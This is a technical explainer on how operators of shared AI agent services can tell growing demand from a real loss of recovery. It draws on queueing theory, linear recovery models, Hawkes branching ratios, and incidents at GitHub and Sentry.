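# Telling rising load from loss of recovery in AI agent ecosystems

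## What load, baseline and recovery mean in an agent ecosystem

An agent ecosystem consists of many AI agents that belong to different parties, interact with one another and share services such as models, tools and computing capacity. An AI agent here is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing at each step whether to use a tool, contact another agent or give its answer. Operators of the shared services track a few metrics: error rates, message rates, prices and latencies (the time a request takes). These metrics change when more agents use a service, but they also change when the service is losing its ability to return to normal after a disturbance, and the two kinds of change can look the same on a chart. The terms for distinguishing them come mostly from ecology, physics and the engineering of large computer systems.

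### Load, baseline and perturbation on one platform

*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production platform whose agents write and test code, analyse data and do office work. The platform runs over 1,000 copies of openly available language models on more than 10,000 GPUs. A two-week sample contains 11.69 million model requests from 1.42 million tasks. Users started about 64% of the tasks, and the rest started automatically. Within a task, the agent sends a request to the model, runs the tool that the model selects, and returns the result in the next request. In these automatic loops, the median time from the start of one request to the start of the next is 8.29 seconds. A task can also call sub-agents. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) divides the work behind a single user request into remote model inference, calls to outside web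 services and local tool use, so a fault in any of these can lengthen the whole chain. The platform would have all the elements of an agent ecosystem if its agents also exchanged direct messages, as agents do in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulated town shared by models from several vendors.

Offered load is the work that arrives from outside per unit of time, before any retries. On this platform, the number of tasks approximates offered load better than the number of requests, because an average task leads to about eight requests, many of them from the agents' own loops. If a is the arrival rate and c is the service capacity (the most work the service can finish per unit of time), then utilisation is ρ = a/c. At ρ = 1 the service has no spare capacity.

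Dashboards often use "utilisation" for how busy the hardware is, which is a different quantity from ρ and a poor substitute for it. Zheng and colleagues found that on weekday nights, request arrivals fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, while GPU utilisation fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the requests are a sample and the GPU readings cover the whole cluster. Requests also vary greatly in length.

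The baseline, b(t), is the value a metric returns to after a disturbance. It can change over time. For example, the normal request rate on a Tuesday afternoon differs from that on a Sunday night, and both gradually rise as more people adopt agents.

A perturbation is a temporary push away from the baseline. It may be a burst of requests, a software deployment or a failover, in which operators move work from one set of machines to another. The code-hosting service GitHub has had both rapid traffic growth and many perturbations. In its availability report for May 2026, GitHub (2026) attributed the growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic development, and listed nine incidents for the month. On 15 May a planned failover misrouted traffic, and at the peak 42% of the runs on GitHub's automation service failed. Engineers corrected the routing at 08:12 UTC, 29 minutes after the problem began. Failure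 rates recovered shortly afterwards, and GitHub closed the incident at 08:48.

The recovery rate, λ, is the rate at which a small deviation from the baseline decays, and its inverse, 1/λ, is the relaxation time. In the failover of 15 May, only the short period just after 08:12 is relevant to λ, because the disturbance continued until then. The 29 minutes before 08:12 reflect how quickly people found the fault, and the time up to 08:48 includes monitoring to confirm the recovery. The published length of an incident is therefore a poor measure of relaxation time.

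### The linear recovery model

The simplest model that contains all these terms treats recovery as a pull towards the baseline that grows with the distance from it:

dx/dt = −λ(x − b) + noise

Here x is the metric, such as latency, and the noise represents the many small disturbances of ordinary operation. *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (2026) uses the same equation, usually called the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, with μ in place of b. In *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025), λ has the opposite sign, so a rising λ means slower recovery.

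The model is a local approximation. Suppose the metric follows some unknown law dx/dt = f(x), with f equal to zero at the baseline. Near the baseline, f is almost a straight line with slope −λ. Morr and Boers (2023) derive the restoring rate this way in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*. The slope must be negative for the baseline to be stable. A large deviation can move the metric outside the region where the straight line fits well, and there the decay need not be exponential.

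With the noise switched off and b constant, the deviation y = x − b obeys dy/dt = −λy, and the solution is

y(t) = y(0) exp(−λt)

About 37% of the deviation remains after one relaxation time, 14% after two and 5% after three. Suppose a model service has a normal latency of 2 seconds and a recovery rate λ of 0.2 per minute, so its relaxation time is 5 minutes. A deployment raises latency to 10 seconds. Latency then falls to about 4.9 seconds after 5 minutes and 2.4 seconds after 15 minutes. If λ were 0.1 per minute, latency would still be 3.8 seconds after 15 minutes.

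Clean, isolated pushes are not always to hand, so researchers in ecology and climate science often infer λ from small everyday fluctuations instead. If the noise has a steady strength σ and no correlation from one moment to the next ("white" noise), the model yields two proxies:

variance of x = σ²/(2λ)

autocorrelation of x at lag Δt = exp(−λΔt)

Both formulas describe the same mechanism. When the pull is weak, each random push takes longer to fade, so pushes accumulate, the metric moves farther from its baseline, and each reading resembles the one before it. Halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 per minute doubles the variance and raises the correlation between readings one minute apart, the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1), from 0.82 to 0.90. Solving the second formula for the relaxation time gives 1/λ = −Δt/ln(AC1). *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies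 this equation to readings at one-minute intervals.

The sampling interval affects how visible a change in recovery is. If a metric relaxes in ten seconds, readings a minute apart have a correlation of about 0.002, and doubling the relaxation time raises this only to 0.05. A dashboard that stores one value a minute will hardly register the change. The statistics also depend on the noise, since burstier demand raises the variance and more persistent demand raises the autocorrelation, even when λ stays the same.

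### Critical slowing down

If a gradual change in conditions weakens the pull until λ reaches zero, the baseline stops being stable and the system moves to another state, sometimes abruptly. The fall of λ towards zero beforehand is called critical slowing down. The idea comes from the physics of phase transitions, and ecologists had adopted it by the 1980s. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews their work. Theory and experiment agree best for the saddle-node bifurcation, a tipping point at which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. In one laboratory, for instance, cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as the experimenters brought them nearer to collapse. The review also describes exceptions. A large enough outside shock can topple a system that was recovering normally, and recovery can slow down and then speed up again with no tipping point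 nearby. Software can also fail without recovery slowing first. GitHub reported that on 6 May nearly every attempt to start a new review thread on a proposed code change began to fail because a 32-bit key in a lookup table had run out of numbers. A counter can approach its limit for years without affecting how fast latency settles after a deployment.

Slow recovery and nearness to collapse are also separate properties. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes engineering resilience, the speed of recovery, from ecological resilience, the size of the shock a system can absorb without shifting to another state. The two can deteriorate together. In an example from *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026), the relaxation time of a warm state roughly doubles between two experimental settings, while its distance from the edge state, which is relevant to whether the system escapes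 the warm state, halves. But measuring one kind of resilience does not measure the other, and λ measures only engineering resilience.

The evidence on the two proxies in populations of language-model agents is thin and not encouraging. *Human Values Matter* (2026) compares simulated communities whose agents hold different values, and interprets a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.985 as slower recovery than one of 0.958. By the formula above, these correspond to relaxation times of about 66 and 23 time steps, so when the autocorrelation is close to 1, modest errors in it become large errors in the relaxation time. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) is a harder test because it checks the proxies against later outcomes. In 84 simulated runs, 18 of which ended in the "capture" of the population's behaviour, variance and autocorrelation scored 0.582 and 0.576 on a scale where 0.5 is chance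 and 1 is perfect warning. An alarm based on variance, with false positives held to at most 10%, came before only one of the 18 captures. The windows were only six rounds long, which is very little data for estimating either quantity, so the result counts more against this particular alarm than against using the proxies as warnings.

### Three cases that look alike on a dashboard

O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, reprinting Google's engineers, defines a dashboard as a summary view of a service's core metrics. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* advises including four "golden signals": latency, traffic, errors and saturation. None of the four measures how quickly a service returns to normal, and an average can mix a change in level with a change in recovery.

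Suppose the imaginary service from above, with a normal latency of 2 seconds, deploys new software at the start of every hour. Each deployment adds 8 seconds of latency, which then decay at a rate λ of 0.2 per minute. This adds 0.67 seconds to the hourly average, so the dashboard shows 2.67 seconds. Some weeks later it shows 3.33. Two explanations fit this average equally well. Normal latency may have risen to 2.67 seconds, perhaps because users now send longer documents, while disturbances fade as fast as before. Or normal latency may still be 2 seconds and λ may have halved, so that the same hourly disturbance now adds 1.33 seconds. If λ has halved, the cause may be heavier load or something else.

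Growth alone can move the baseline without changing recovery. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by the measurement company Ookla of 471 days of data from Downdetector, a site where users report outages. Reports about Anthropic's assistant Claude were close to zero in early 2025 and settled at a higher level from mid-July as adoption rose. More users file more reports even if the service is no worse. Ookla also counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its own median number of reports for the whole period. Claude had 39 such days in the first quarter of 2026, out of 51 for four AI assistants together. But the near-absence of reports in the first half of 2025 lowers Claude's median, so growth alone may account for some of the 39 days, and the count doesn't show how many of the rest reflect real problems with the service.

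Recovery can also slow because utilisation is higher. A service with little spare capacity takes longer to clear a backlog, an effect which can be calculated with queueing theory. λ really does fall, and users wait longer after every disturbance, but removing load reverses the slowing. On 4 May, GitHub was making a routine change to a large database table. The change had run for several hours without trouble when traffic climbed towards its weekly peak, and the two together exhausted the database's connections. Engineers paused the change, and the services that depended on the database recovered soon afterwards. This incident shows the reversal, but it involved outright saturation and provides no measurement of λ at different loads.

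Only slower recovery at the same offered load and the same nominal capacity counts as loss of recovery. Offered load excludes retries, so if agents retry more aggressively and overload a service, the slowing counts as loss of recovery even though total traffic has risen. Nominal capacity is what the operator has provisioned, so slowing also counts if it happens because the software has stopped using some of the provisioned machines. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) gives a theoretical example, a model of coordination in which recovery time grows without limit as the strength of a feedback approaches a threshold, with load playing no part.

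An outage at Sentry, a company that makes error-tracking software, shows how such a feedback can work. Dubey recounts in *Seer fixes Seer* that on 21 February 2026 the summaries written by Seer, Sentry's debugging agent, began to fail in the European Union, where 80 to 90% of requests were lost. The trigger was a partial fault in a Google model service. Sentry had reserved capacity in one region and was using about 12% of it, and most calls to that region were still succeeding. But Sentry's own code removed any region from use after six failures within a short window, however many calls succeeded. It removed the reserved region, and all traffic moved to regions without guaranteed capacity. These began to refuse requests, and the code removed them in turn until none was left. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes the general pattern, in which a failure grows through positive feedback.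 In the most severe cases, the feedback keeps a system down after the trigger has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. Dubey does not give a before-and-after measurement of λ for the Sentry outage.

Each case needs a different remedy. A moved baseline needs either nothing or a new alert threshold. Slowing under load needs more capacity. GitHub more than doubled its effective capacity in four months. It had started in October 2025 on a plan for ten times its scale, but by February 2026 it had concluded that it must prepare for thirty times its present scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. Loss of recovery needs a repair to the system's feedbacks, and extra capacity may not help, as in Sentry's case, where 88% of the reservation was idle. Operators who leave an old threshold on a growing service get false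 alarms, and according to the O'Reilly extract, staff who get too many of these start to skim or ignore them. Operators who raise the threshold on a service that is losing recovery lose a warning they needed. Sentry has had to use all three remedies on the same product. It bought the European reservation after an earlier rise in load led to a wave of refused requests. It is replacing the limit of six errors, which was set for the load of months before, with one based on the error rate. The outage itself ended within minutes of a six-line code fix.

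## How rising load slows recovery in a shared service

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can predict how much longer a service with little spare capacity takes to clear a backlog. Its simplest model leaves out most of what happens inside a language-model service, but it explains why recovery slows much faster than latency rises.

### The simplest queue

Requests arrive at random at an average rate a, and a single server processes them one at a time, at an average rate c while it is busy. The arrivals are independent of one another. Processing times vary around a mean of 1/c, and very long ones are exponentially rare. Textbooks call this the M/M/1 queue. If the utilisation ρ = a/c is below 1, the queue has stable averages:

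mean number in the system = ρ/(1 − ρ)

mean time in the system = 1/(c − a)

Both include the request that the server is working on, so the mean time is the latency that users experience.

Suppose a server completes c = 100 requests per second and a burst leaves 100 extra requests waiting. New requests keep arriving at a rate of a per second, so the backlog shrinks by only c − a requests per second. It clears in 2 seconds when a = 50 and in 20 seconds when a = 95. The server works equally fast in both cases, but at a = 95 new requests take up 95% of its capacity, leaving only 5% for the backlog.

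High utilisation also makes ordinary deviations larger. The standard deviation of the number in the system is √ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1.4 requests at ρ = 0.5 and 19.5 at ρ = 0.95. A typical deviation is therefore about 14 times as large at the higher utilisation, and it drains at a tenth of the speed. Together these slow recovery by a factor of roughly 140. The exact formula for the relaxation time gives 134:

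relaxation time = 1/(c(1 − √ρ)²)

Once the queue first empties, it behaves as if the burst had never happened. The probability that the server stays continuously busy for a time t falls roughly as exp(−t/T), where T is the relaxation time given by the formula.

*Relaxation times for queueing systems*, a 1984 survey by Blanc and van Doorn, confirms the formula. Its table gives the relaxation time T as 11.66 mean processing times at ρ = 0.5, 89.72 at 0.8 and 379.7 at 0.9. If the queue starts empty, the probability that it is empty at a later time t approaches its long-run value roughly as exp(−t/T). The mean queue length has the same T if the queue starts from a limited length. According to the survey, T is a conservative measure because the deviation shrinks by an additional factor of (t/T) to the power −3/2, so the queue gets close to normal sooner than exp(−t/T) alone would suggest.

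Morse had used the term "relaxation time" earlier, in *Stochastic Properties of Waiting Lines* (1955), but defined it as the mean time a deviation in queue length takes to return 1/e, or 37%, of the way to the average. In a purely exponential decay, that is about 0.46 of the time the deviation takes to shrink to 37% of its size. Such definitions differ by constant factors, so operators can safely compare relaxation times only if they measured them in the same way, but the dependence on load is the same. Morse found that as ρ approaches 1, the relaxation time grows as 1/(1 − ρ)², while the mean queue length grows as 1/(1 − ρ). Halving the spare capacity of a busy service thus roughly doubles the queue and quadruples the relaxation time. Morse considered the slow return "often more detrimental" than the longer line.

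### One service at different loads

For a service with a fixed capacity of 100 requests a second, the formulas give:

| Arrivals per second | Utilisation ρ | Mean number in system | Mean latency | Relaxation time | Time to clear 100 extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 ms | 0.12 s | 2 s |
| 80 | 0.8 | 4 | 50 ms | 0.9 s | 5 s |
| 90 | 0.9 | 9 | 100 ms | 3.8 s | 10 s |
| 95 | 0.95 | 19 | 200 ms | 15.6 s | 20 s |

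Between the first row and the last, arrivals less than double, but latency rises tenfold and the relaxation time rises 134-fold. An operator who watches only latency will underestimate how much recovery has slowed.

The last column rises only tenfold because a large backlog shrinks at a nearly constant rate of c − a requests per second, not exponentially, until it is about as small as the ordinary fluctuations. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* that a full queue without retries empties in a time proportional to its length. In the linear recovery model, by contrast, a deviation takes the same time to halve whatever its size. Recovery times after a small deployment and after a large outage are therefore not comparable, even at the same load.

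If arrivals rise from 50 to 100 requests a second and capacity rises from 100 to 200, the message rate doubles but utilisation stays at 0.5. Latency falls from 20 to 10 ms, and the relaxation time halves, from 0.12 to 0.06 seconds. A service that adds capacity in step with demand recovers faster as it grows, so a rising message rate is not evidence of slower recovery.

Finally, let arrivals stay at 50 a second while capacity falls from 100 to 55.6. Utilisation rises to 0.9, latency rises from 20 to 180 ms, and the relaxation time rises from 0.12 to 6.8 seconds. If the operator is still paying for a capacity of 100, this is a loss of recovery. A dashboard that divides arrivals by provisioned capacity may not reveal it, because it still shows 50%. Utilisation alone does not determine how fast a service recovers. The healthy service at ρ = 0.9 has a shorter relaxation time, 3.8 seconds, because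 its server does everything faster.

### Whether slowing under load is a false alarm

Rising load can slow recovery even when the service has no fault. An engineer looking for faults may therefore want to treat this slowing as a false alarm and correct for it. The opposite view is that slow recovery at high utilisation is the warning an operator needs, whatever the cause.

In a simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, a server that could process 10 requests a second received 9.5. Clients waited 9 seconds for an answer and then retried, up to three times. Arrivals jumped to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned to 9.5. Ten minutes later, retries were still keeping the queue full. When the researchers instead throttled arrivals to 8 a second after the same spike, the queue cleared quickly. The server had no fault, and whether the burst caused a lasting failure depended on whether utilisation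 afterwards was 95% or 80%. An operator who dismissed slow recovery at 95% as "only load" would therefore have dismissed the cause of the danger. But the simulation doesn't show that measuring relaxation time would have warned an operator before the spike, and a utilisation gauge reading 95% would also have given a warning.

A fault at a quiet hour shows why it helps to subtract the effect of load. Suppose the service with a capacity of 100 requests a second receives 80 a second by day and 50 by night. One night a fault removes a fifth of its capacity. Latency rises from 20 to 33 ms, and the relaxation time from 0.12 to 0.29 seconds. Both remain well below their usual daytime values of 50 ms and 0.9 seconds, so an alarm set to allow those values does not go off. In the morning arrivals climb to 80 a second, equal to the remaining capacity, and the queue grows without limit. The operator could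 have detected the fault hours before users noticed anything by comparing the night's relaxation time with its usual value at 50 requests a second, since it was 2.4 times as long as usual.

An operator deciding whether to add capacity or turn work away needs the unadjusted relaxation time, because a burst does the same damage whether growth or a fault has left capacity short. An engineer looking for a fault needs the part of the slowing that load does not explain. If load explains all of it, measuring recovery adds little to a utilisation gauge, which is easier to read. Most of the measurement's value is therefore in the unexplained part, unless the operator does not know the service's true capacity. This is common in language-model serving, and slow recovery may then be the first sign that little capacity is left.

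### Why each service has its own curve

The single-server formula describes one curve of relaxation time against utilisation. Real services have other curves, and some of the differences are large.

Most services run on many servers. Blanc and van Doorn report that the formula, with c as the combined capacity, then holds only above a critical utilisation: 0.11 for two servers, 0.34 for five and 0.50 for ten. Below it, recovery is slower than the formula predicts, because each request is processed by one server and idle servers can't speed it up. *On the rate of convergence to stationarity of the M/M/N queue* (2010) finds a similar transition in very large pools. With unlimited servers, the relaxation time is the mean processing time at any load. Suppose 100 servers each process one request a second, so that c is again 100. At ρ = 0.5, the relaxation time is about 1 second instead of the 0.12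 seconds the formula gives. At ρ = 0.95, the formula holds and gives 15.6 seconds. For this pool, the same rise in utilisation therefore slows recovery about 16-fold, instead of the 134-fold the formula predicts.

Agents also call services in chains and in loops. *Series Jackson networks and non-crossing probabilities* (2008) proves that a chain of single-server stations has the same relaxation time as its bottleneck. A tool with plenty of spare capacity could therefore lose some of it without changing the chain's relaxation time, and an operator who times only whole tasks may miss the fault. Blanc and van Doorn show that when jobs loop back to the same queue, the relaxation time is multiplied by the average number of visits, even though utilisation is unchanged. On the production platform that Zheng and colleagues describe, each task leads to about eight model requests. At ρ = 0.9 and c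 = 100, eight visits would lengthen the relaxation time from 3.8 to 30 seconds. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that a task rejoins the queue immediately, whereas agents usually run a tool first.

Variable job sizes slow recovery further. At ρ = 0.9, the survey's tables give a relaxation time of 187 mean processing times if all jobs are equally long, 380 if job lengths are exponentially distributed, as in the simplest queue, and more than 1,500 if the variance of job length is seven times the square of the mean. These results assume that extremely long jobs are exponentially rare. If job sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous jobs make up much of the work, recovery need not be exponential, and a single relaxation time may not describe it. A queue with a few very long agent tasks may look stuck and then clear suddenly when they finish.

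Rate limits and bounded queues speed up recovery. Suppose the service with c = 100 and a = 95 refuses any request that arrives when 20 are already in the system. Blanc and van Doorn's formula for this case shows the relaxation time falling from 15.6 to 0.45 seconds, but the service refuses about 2.7% of requests. As arrivals increase far beyond capacity, the relaxation time approaches zero, because an overloaded bounded queue is normally full and refills almost at once. Fast recovery of latency then doesn't show that the service is healthy, because the overload appears as refused requests instead.

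### Autoscaling

An autoscaler is software that adds servers when a metric such as latency or queue length rises, so it changes c during the recovery, but only after a delay. In *FluidPD*, Ramesh, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this delay for a small language model on up to eight GPUs. A new worker took a median of 111 seconds to be ready after the decision to add it, and never less than 100. Nearly all of that time went into starting the software, loading the model and preparing the GPU. In a separate test with a fixed number of workers, they replayed a burst that raised incoming text from about 45,000 to 66,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. The wait for the first token stayed high after demand had fallen, because new requests queued behind the backlog. It exceeded its 2-second target for 25 seconds, so a worker that took 111 seconds to start would have been ready too late to help.

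*InferScale* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a burst from 20 to 120 requests a second. An autoscaler missed the latency target in 60 of the burst's 61 seconds, while six permanently running copies of the service met it throughout. The experimenters set the startup delay to 45 seconds, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but is not a typical figure. *TokenScale* (2025) reports that bursts cause missed latency targets almost immediately, leaving an autoscaler little time to react, and that spare capacity alone does not solve the problem.

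For the first minute or two after a disturbance, an autoscaled service has fixed capacity, and its recovery slows with load much as in an ordinary queue. If the backlog lasts longer, new servers come online and shorten the recovery, so the curve of recovery time against load can flatten just where the formula is steepest. Over hours, a good autoscaler keeps utilisation roughly constant, so demand can grow a great deal with little effect on latency. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, raised the load on a cluster fourfold, and their controller missed a latency target in only 7 of 127 control cycles.

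Autoscaling can also hide a fault. If a software update slows every server, the autoscaler adds servers until latency is acceptable again, and recovery may look normal too. The fault then shows up as an increase in the number of servers the service needs for a given amount of work.

### Batching and memory in language-model servers

A language-model server uses continuous batching to process many requests at once. In each pass through the model, it can produce one token for every request whose answer it is generating, and new requests join the batch between passes. In the model of Ramani and Tantawi, a pass with X active requests takes a time α + Xδ, where α is a fixed overhead and δ is the time each additional request adds. Requests therefore slow each other down before any queue has formed. Total throughput is proportional to X/(α + Xδ), which rises with X and levels off at 1/δ. Capacity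 is therefore not a fixed number c, because a fuller batch uses the hardware more efficiently.

The model predicted the average interval between output tokens to within about 5% for one language model and 8% for another. For the wait before the first token, the errors were 14% and 16%. But the tests covered only light to moderate load. The model also assumes random arrivals, as in the simplest queue. Its developers say this makes its predictions too optimistic for bursty traffic, and increasingly so as load approaches saturation, which is where recovery slows most.

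Capacity also depends on the kind of work. A server stores intermediate results for every token of every active request in a key-value cache, which often fills up before the processor reaches its limit. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, estimate capacity by dividing the available memory by the memory that an average request occupies, summed over all the passes it needs. This sum roughly quadruples if prompts and answers both double in length, because each request then occupies about twice the memory for about twice as long. In tests on one type of GPU, the estimates were within 10% of the measured capacity. The GPU could complete 3.0 to 3.7 requests a second from three mixes of short and medium-length requests, but only 0.61 a second from a collection of questions about long documents. With 2 requests arriving each second,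 the same GPU would be about 60% utilised on an even mix of prompts and answers but badly overloaded on the long documents, so the arrival rate alone would not reveal the overload.

A service's capacity also depends on the balance between reading prompts and writing answers. Some operators assign these tasks to separate groups of workers. Ramesh and colleagues sent 35 requests a second to eight workers, five for prompts and three for answers. On conversations, 98.6% of requests met their latency targets. On coding requests, which have long prompts and short answers, only 10.4% did. Assigning seven workers to prompts and one to answers raised this to 94.0%. The workers had enough total capacity for the coding requests, but the first split left too much of it in the group writing answers. In one day of traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the ratio of input to output tokens varied from 16.9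 to 49.4, so a service's capacity can change several times in a day.

A server near its memory limit can lose capacity because of how it batches requests. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) analyses servers that admit a request whenever it currently fits into memory. Each admitted request then grows with every token it produces. When memory overflows, the server evicts some requests, discards their stored results and recomputes them later. In one simulation, the server could in theory complete 1.64 requests per step, but a backlog began to build once arrivals exceeded 1.00. At 1.40 arrivals per step, the queue grew steadily even though nominal utilisation was 85%. Limiting admissions to the sustainable rate prevents most of these evictions. The capacity loss is greatest when all answers have the same length, because the requests then grow and finish together.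 In another simulation, mixing answers of 20 and 21 tokens on the same machines cut evictions by 94%. Answers in ordinary conversations vary more than this, but agents also request many short, fixed-format answers, such as the choice of a tool, which are close to equal in length.

An operator therefore has to measure the curve for each service, and to measure load in units of work, such as tokens or memory, as well as in requests. A curve measured one month may be wrong the next if agents have started sending longer documents or the operator has changed the batching rules. The operator may then blame a fault for slowing that is now normal at that load.

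## Outside demand and the load that agents create themselves

In the queueing formulas, requests arrive at a rate a, but in an agent ecosystem many requests are reactions to earlier ones. An agent that gets no answer sends its request again. An answer prompts a follow-up request, and a message to one agent can lead it to contact several others. Total traffic therefore includes both outside demand and the system's own reactions, and it can stay constant while their proportions change.

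Total traffic is a poor measure of load because it includes retries. Suppose a fault slows a service and agents begin to retry. The message rate rises, which looks like growing demand on the dashboard. An operator who then adjusts for "higher load" when judging the slow recovery will hide the fault, because the fault caused the extra load. Offered load therefore excludes retries, although they still use capacity and count in the denominator of an error rate.

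### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further messages that one message directly triggers. If n = 0.5, then 100 messages from outside trigger 50 more, those trigger 25, and so on, until there are 200 in total. In general, each outside message leads to 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) messages, including itself, so

total traffic = outside traffic/(1 − n)

The formula holds if n is below 1 and outside traffic is steady. The share of all messages that the system generates itself then equals n. The multiplier rises steeply as n approaches 1, from 2 at n = 0.5 to 10 at n = 0.9 and 20 at n = 0.95. Above n = 1, a single message can set off a cascade that grows until a rate limit or a full queue stops it.

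A high branching ratio n is normal for agents. On Zheng and colleagues' production platform, with about eight model requests per task, n is about 0.88 if only the first request of each task counts as outside traffic. Most of these requests belong to loops in which each request leads to at most one other. Such loops cannot push n above 1 however long they run, but retries and messages to several agents at once can. An operator therefore learns more from a change in n than from its level.

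### Equal traffic, slower recovery

The branching ratio also affects how long a burst of messages takes to fade. The standard model for this is the Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied a version with exponential memory to price changes. Written for messages, with r(t) for the expected total message rate, it is

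r(t) = a + nβ Σ exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here a is the outside arrival rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all past messages. Each message raises the rate by nβ, and this increase decays at rate β, so a message triggers n others on average, after a mean delay of 1/β.

The recovery rate follows from this equation. The triggered part of the traffic, r − a, decays at the rate β, while new messages replenish it. On average,

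dr/dt = −β(r − a) + nβr = −β(1 − n)(r − a/(1 − n))

This is the linear recovery model again. The baseline is a/(1 − n), as in the formula for total traffic, and the recovery rate is

λ = β(1 − n)

Suppose an ecosystem has β = 1 per second and n = 0.5, and receives 500 outside messages a second. Its total traffic is 1,000 messages a second and its relaxation time is 2 seconds. The table compares this state with two later ones.

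| | Outside messages per second | n | Total messages per second | Relaxation time | Total messages from 100 extra outside messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2 s | 200 |
| Agents react more to one another | 100 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 10 s | 1,000 |
| Outside demand doubles | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 2 s | 200 |

An alarm based on total traffic would go off in the wrong case. Total traffic doubles when outside demand doubles, although recovery is unchanged, but it stays the same in the case where n rises to 0.9. At n = 0.9, the same outside burst produces five times as many messages as at n = 0.5, and they take five times as long to fade. If a disturbance raises the message rate by 200 a second, the excess after ten seconds is about 1 a second at n = 0.5 but 74 a second at n = 0.9. Outside traffic also changed when n rose, but the slowing still counts as loss of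 recovery because λ does not depend on a in this model. At n = 0.9, the relaxation time would still be 10 seconds with 500 outside messages a second.

Recovery depends on the speed of reactions as well as their number. If n rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while agents become twice as fast, so that β rises from 1 to 2, λ stays at 0.5 per second. Total traffic doubles, but recovery is as fast as before. An operator who tracks only n would wrongly report a loss of recovery.

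The relaxation time is a little over a minute if n = 0.88 and 1/β is roughly 8.29 seconds, the time between successive requests on Zheng and colleagues' platform. A burst of new tasks would keep the request rate above normal for a minute or more even if the servers had unlimited capacity. Queues at busy servers, which the Hawkes model leaves out, lengthen the recovery further.

### Estimating the branching ratio

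The most reliable way to find n is to count messages. If each message triggered by another carries that message's identifier, n is the share of messages that carry one. If an operator can measure outside traffic where it enters the system, then n = 1 − outside/total.

But in an ecosystem with many owners, it is often unclear what counts as outside. Suppose a company counts 500 incoming messages a second from outside and 1,000 in total, and concludes that n = 0.5. If half of the incoming messages come from partners' agents reacting to the company's agents, only 250 a second are really outside traffic, and n is 0.75. With only its own logs, the company cannot identify any chain of messages that leaves its systems and comes back. If reactions take equally long in both cases, the relaxation time is twice what the company believes.

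When the messages' parents weren't recorded, analysts have to infer n from the times of the messages. They usually use maximum likelihood, which finds the values of a, n and β that make the observed times most probable. If the model holds a constant, only triggering can make messages bunch together more than they would by chance, so more bunching leads to a higher estimate of n.

Filimonov and Sornette used this method on 24.3 million price changes of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index between 1998 and 2010. They analysed windows of 10 to 30 minutes, in which outside activity could be treated as constant. Their estimate of n was about 0.3 until mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They attributed the rise to automated trading. To check whether n merely reflected how busy the market was, they kept the number of price changes on each day but randomised their times. The randomised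 data did not reproduce the high values.

The same paper compares two days in 2010 on which prices fell by similar amounts and trading volume surged about equally. On 27 April, the fall followed downgrades of Greek and Portuguese debt, and n stayed within its normal range. On 6 May, the day of the "flash crash", in which trading programs reacted to one another, n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the peak. Fifteen minutes before the peak, the rate of trading was still growing much as it had on 27 April, but n was already unusually high. Such a signal would be useful to an operator of an agent ecosystem. However, the comparison covers only two days, chosen after the event, so it does not show how often n rises without a crash.

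### How changing demand imitates self-generated traffic

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the rise. They analysed the same contract from 1998 to 2011 in two-month windows and assumed that the influence of past events fades much more slowly than exponentially. Their estimate of n was close to 1 throughout, so by their account the market had always been near the critical point where its activity would sustain itself without any news. They argued that 30-minute windows miss all reactions that take longer. When they simulated markets with n fixed at exactly 1 and the fastest reactions speeding up over the years, the earlier method gave estimates that were below 1 and rose steadily, much as in the earlier study. The apparent growth in n could therefore have come from faster reactions alone. Hardiman and colleagues agreed that short-term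 reactions had increased.

*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) replied that long windows have a worse problem, because outside activity changes from day to day. Filimonov and Sornette simulated trading days on which no event triggered any other, so the true n was 0, and gave each day the event rate of a real one. With two-month windows, the estimate of n was close to 1 for almost the whole 14 years. In another simulation, the true n was 0.5 and outside activity differed between the two halves of the data. A 40% difference raised the estimate to 0.9, and a 60% difference raised it to 1. The usual check on the fit did not reveal the error.

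Two of the causes they discuss could easily occur in an agent ecosystem. One is a sudden outside event. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the average daily pattern of trading, but on 18 September 2007 activity jumped at about 14:00, when the US central bank announced a lower interest rate than investors expected. The average pattern does not include that jump, so the fit counts much of the extra activity as self-generated. A product launch that sends users to an agent service would have the same effect. The other cause is record-keeping. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events, grouped them into bundles one second apart, then spread each bundle over a millisecond, and the estimate of n was 0.86. Software that writes its logs in batches can create this false bunching too.

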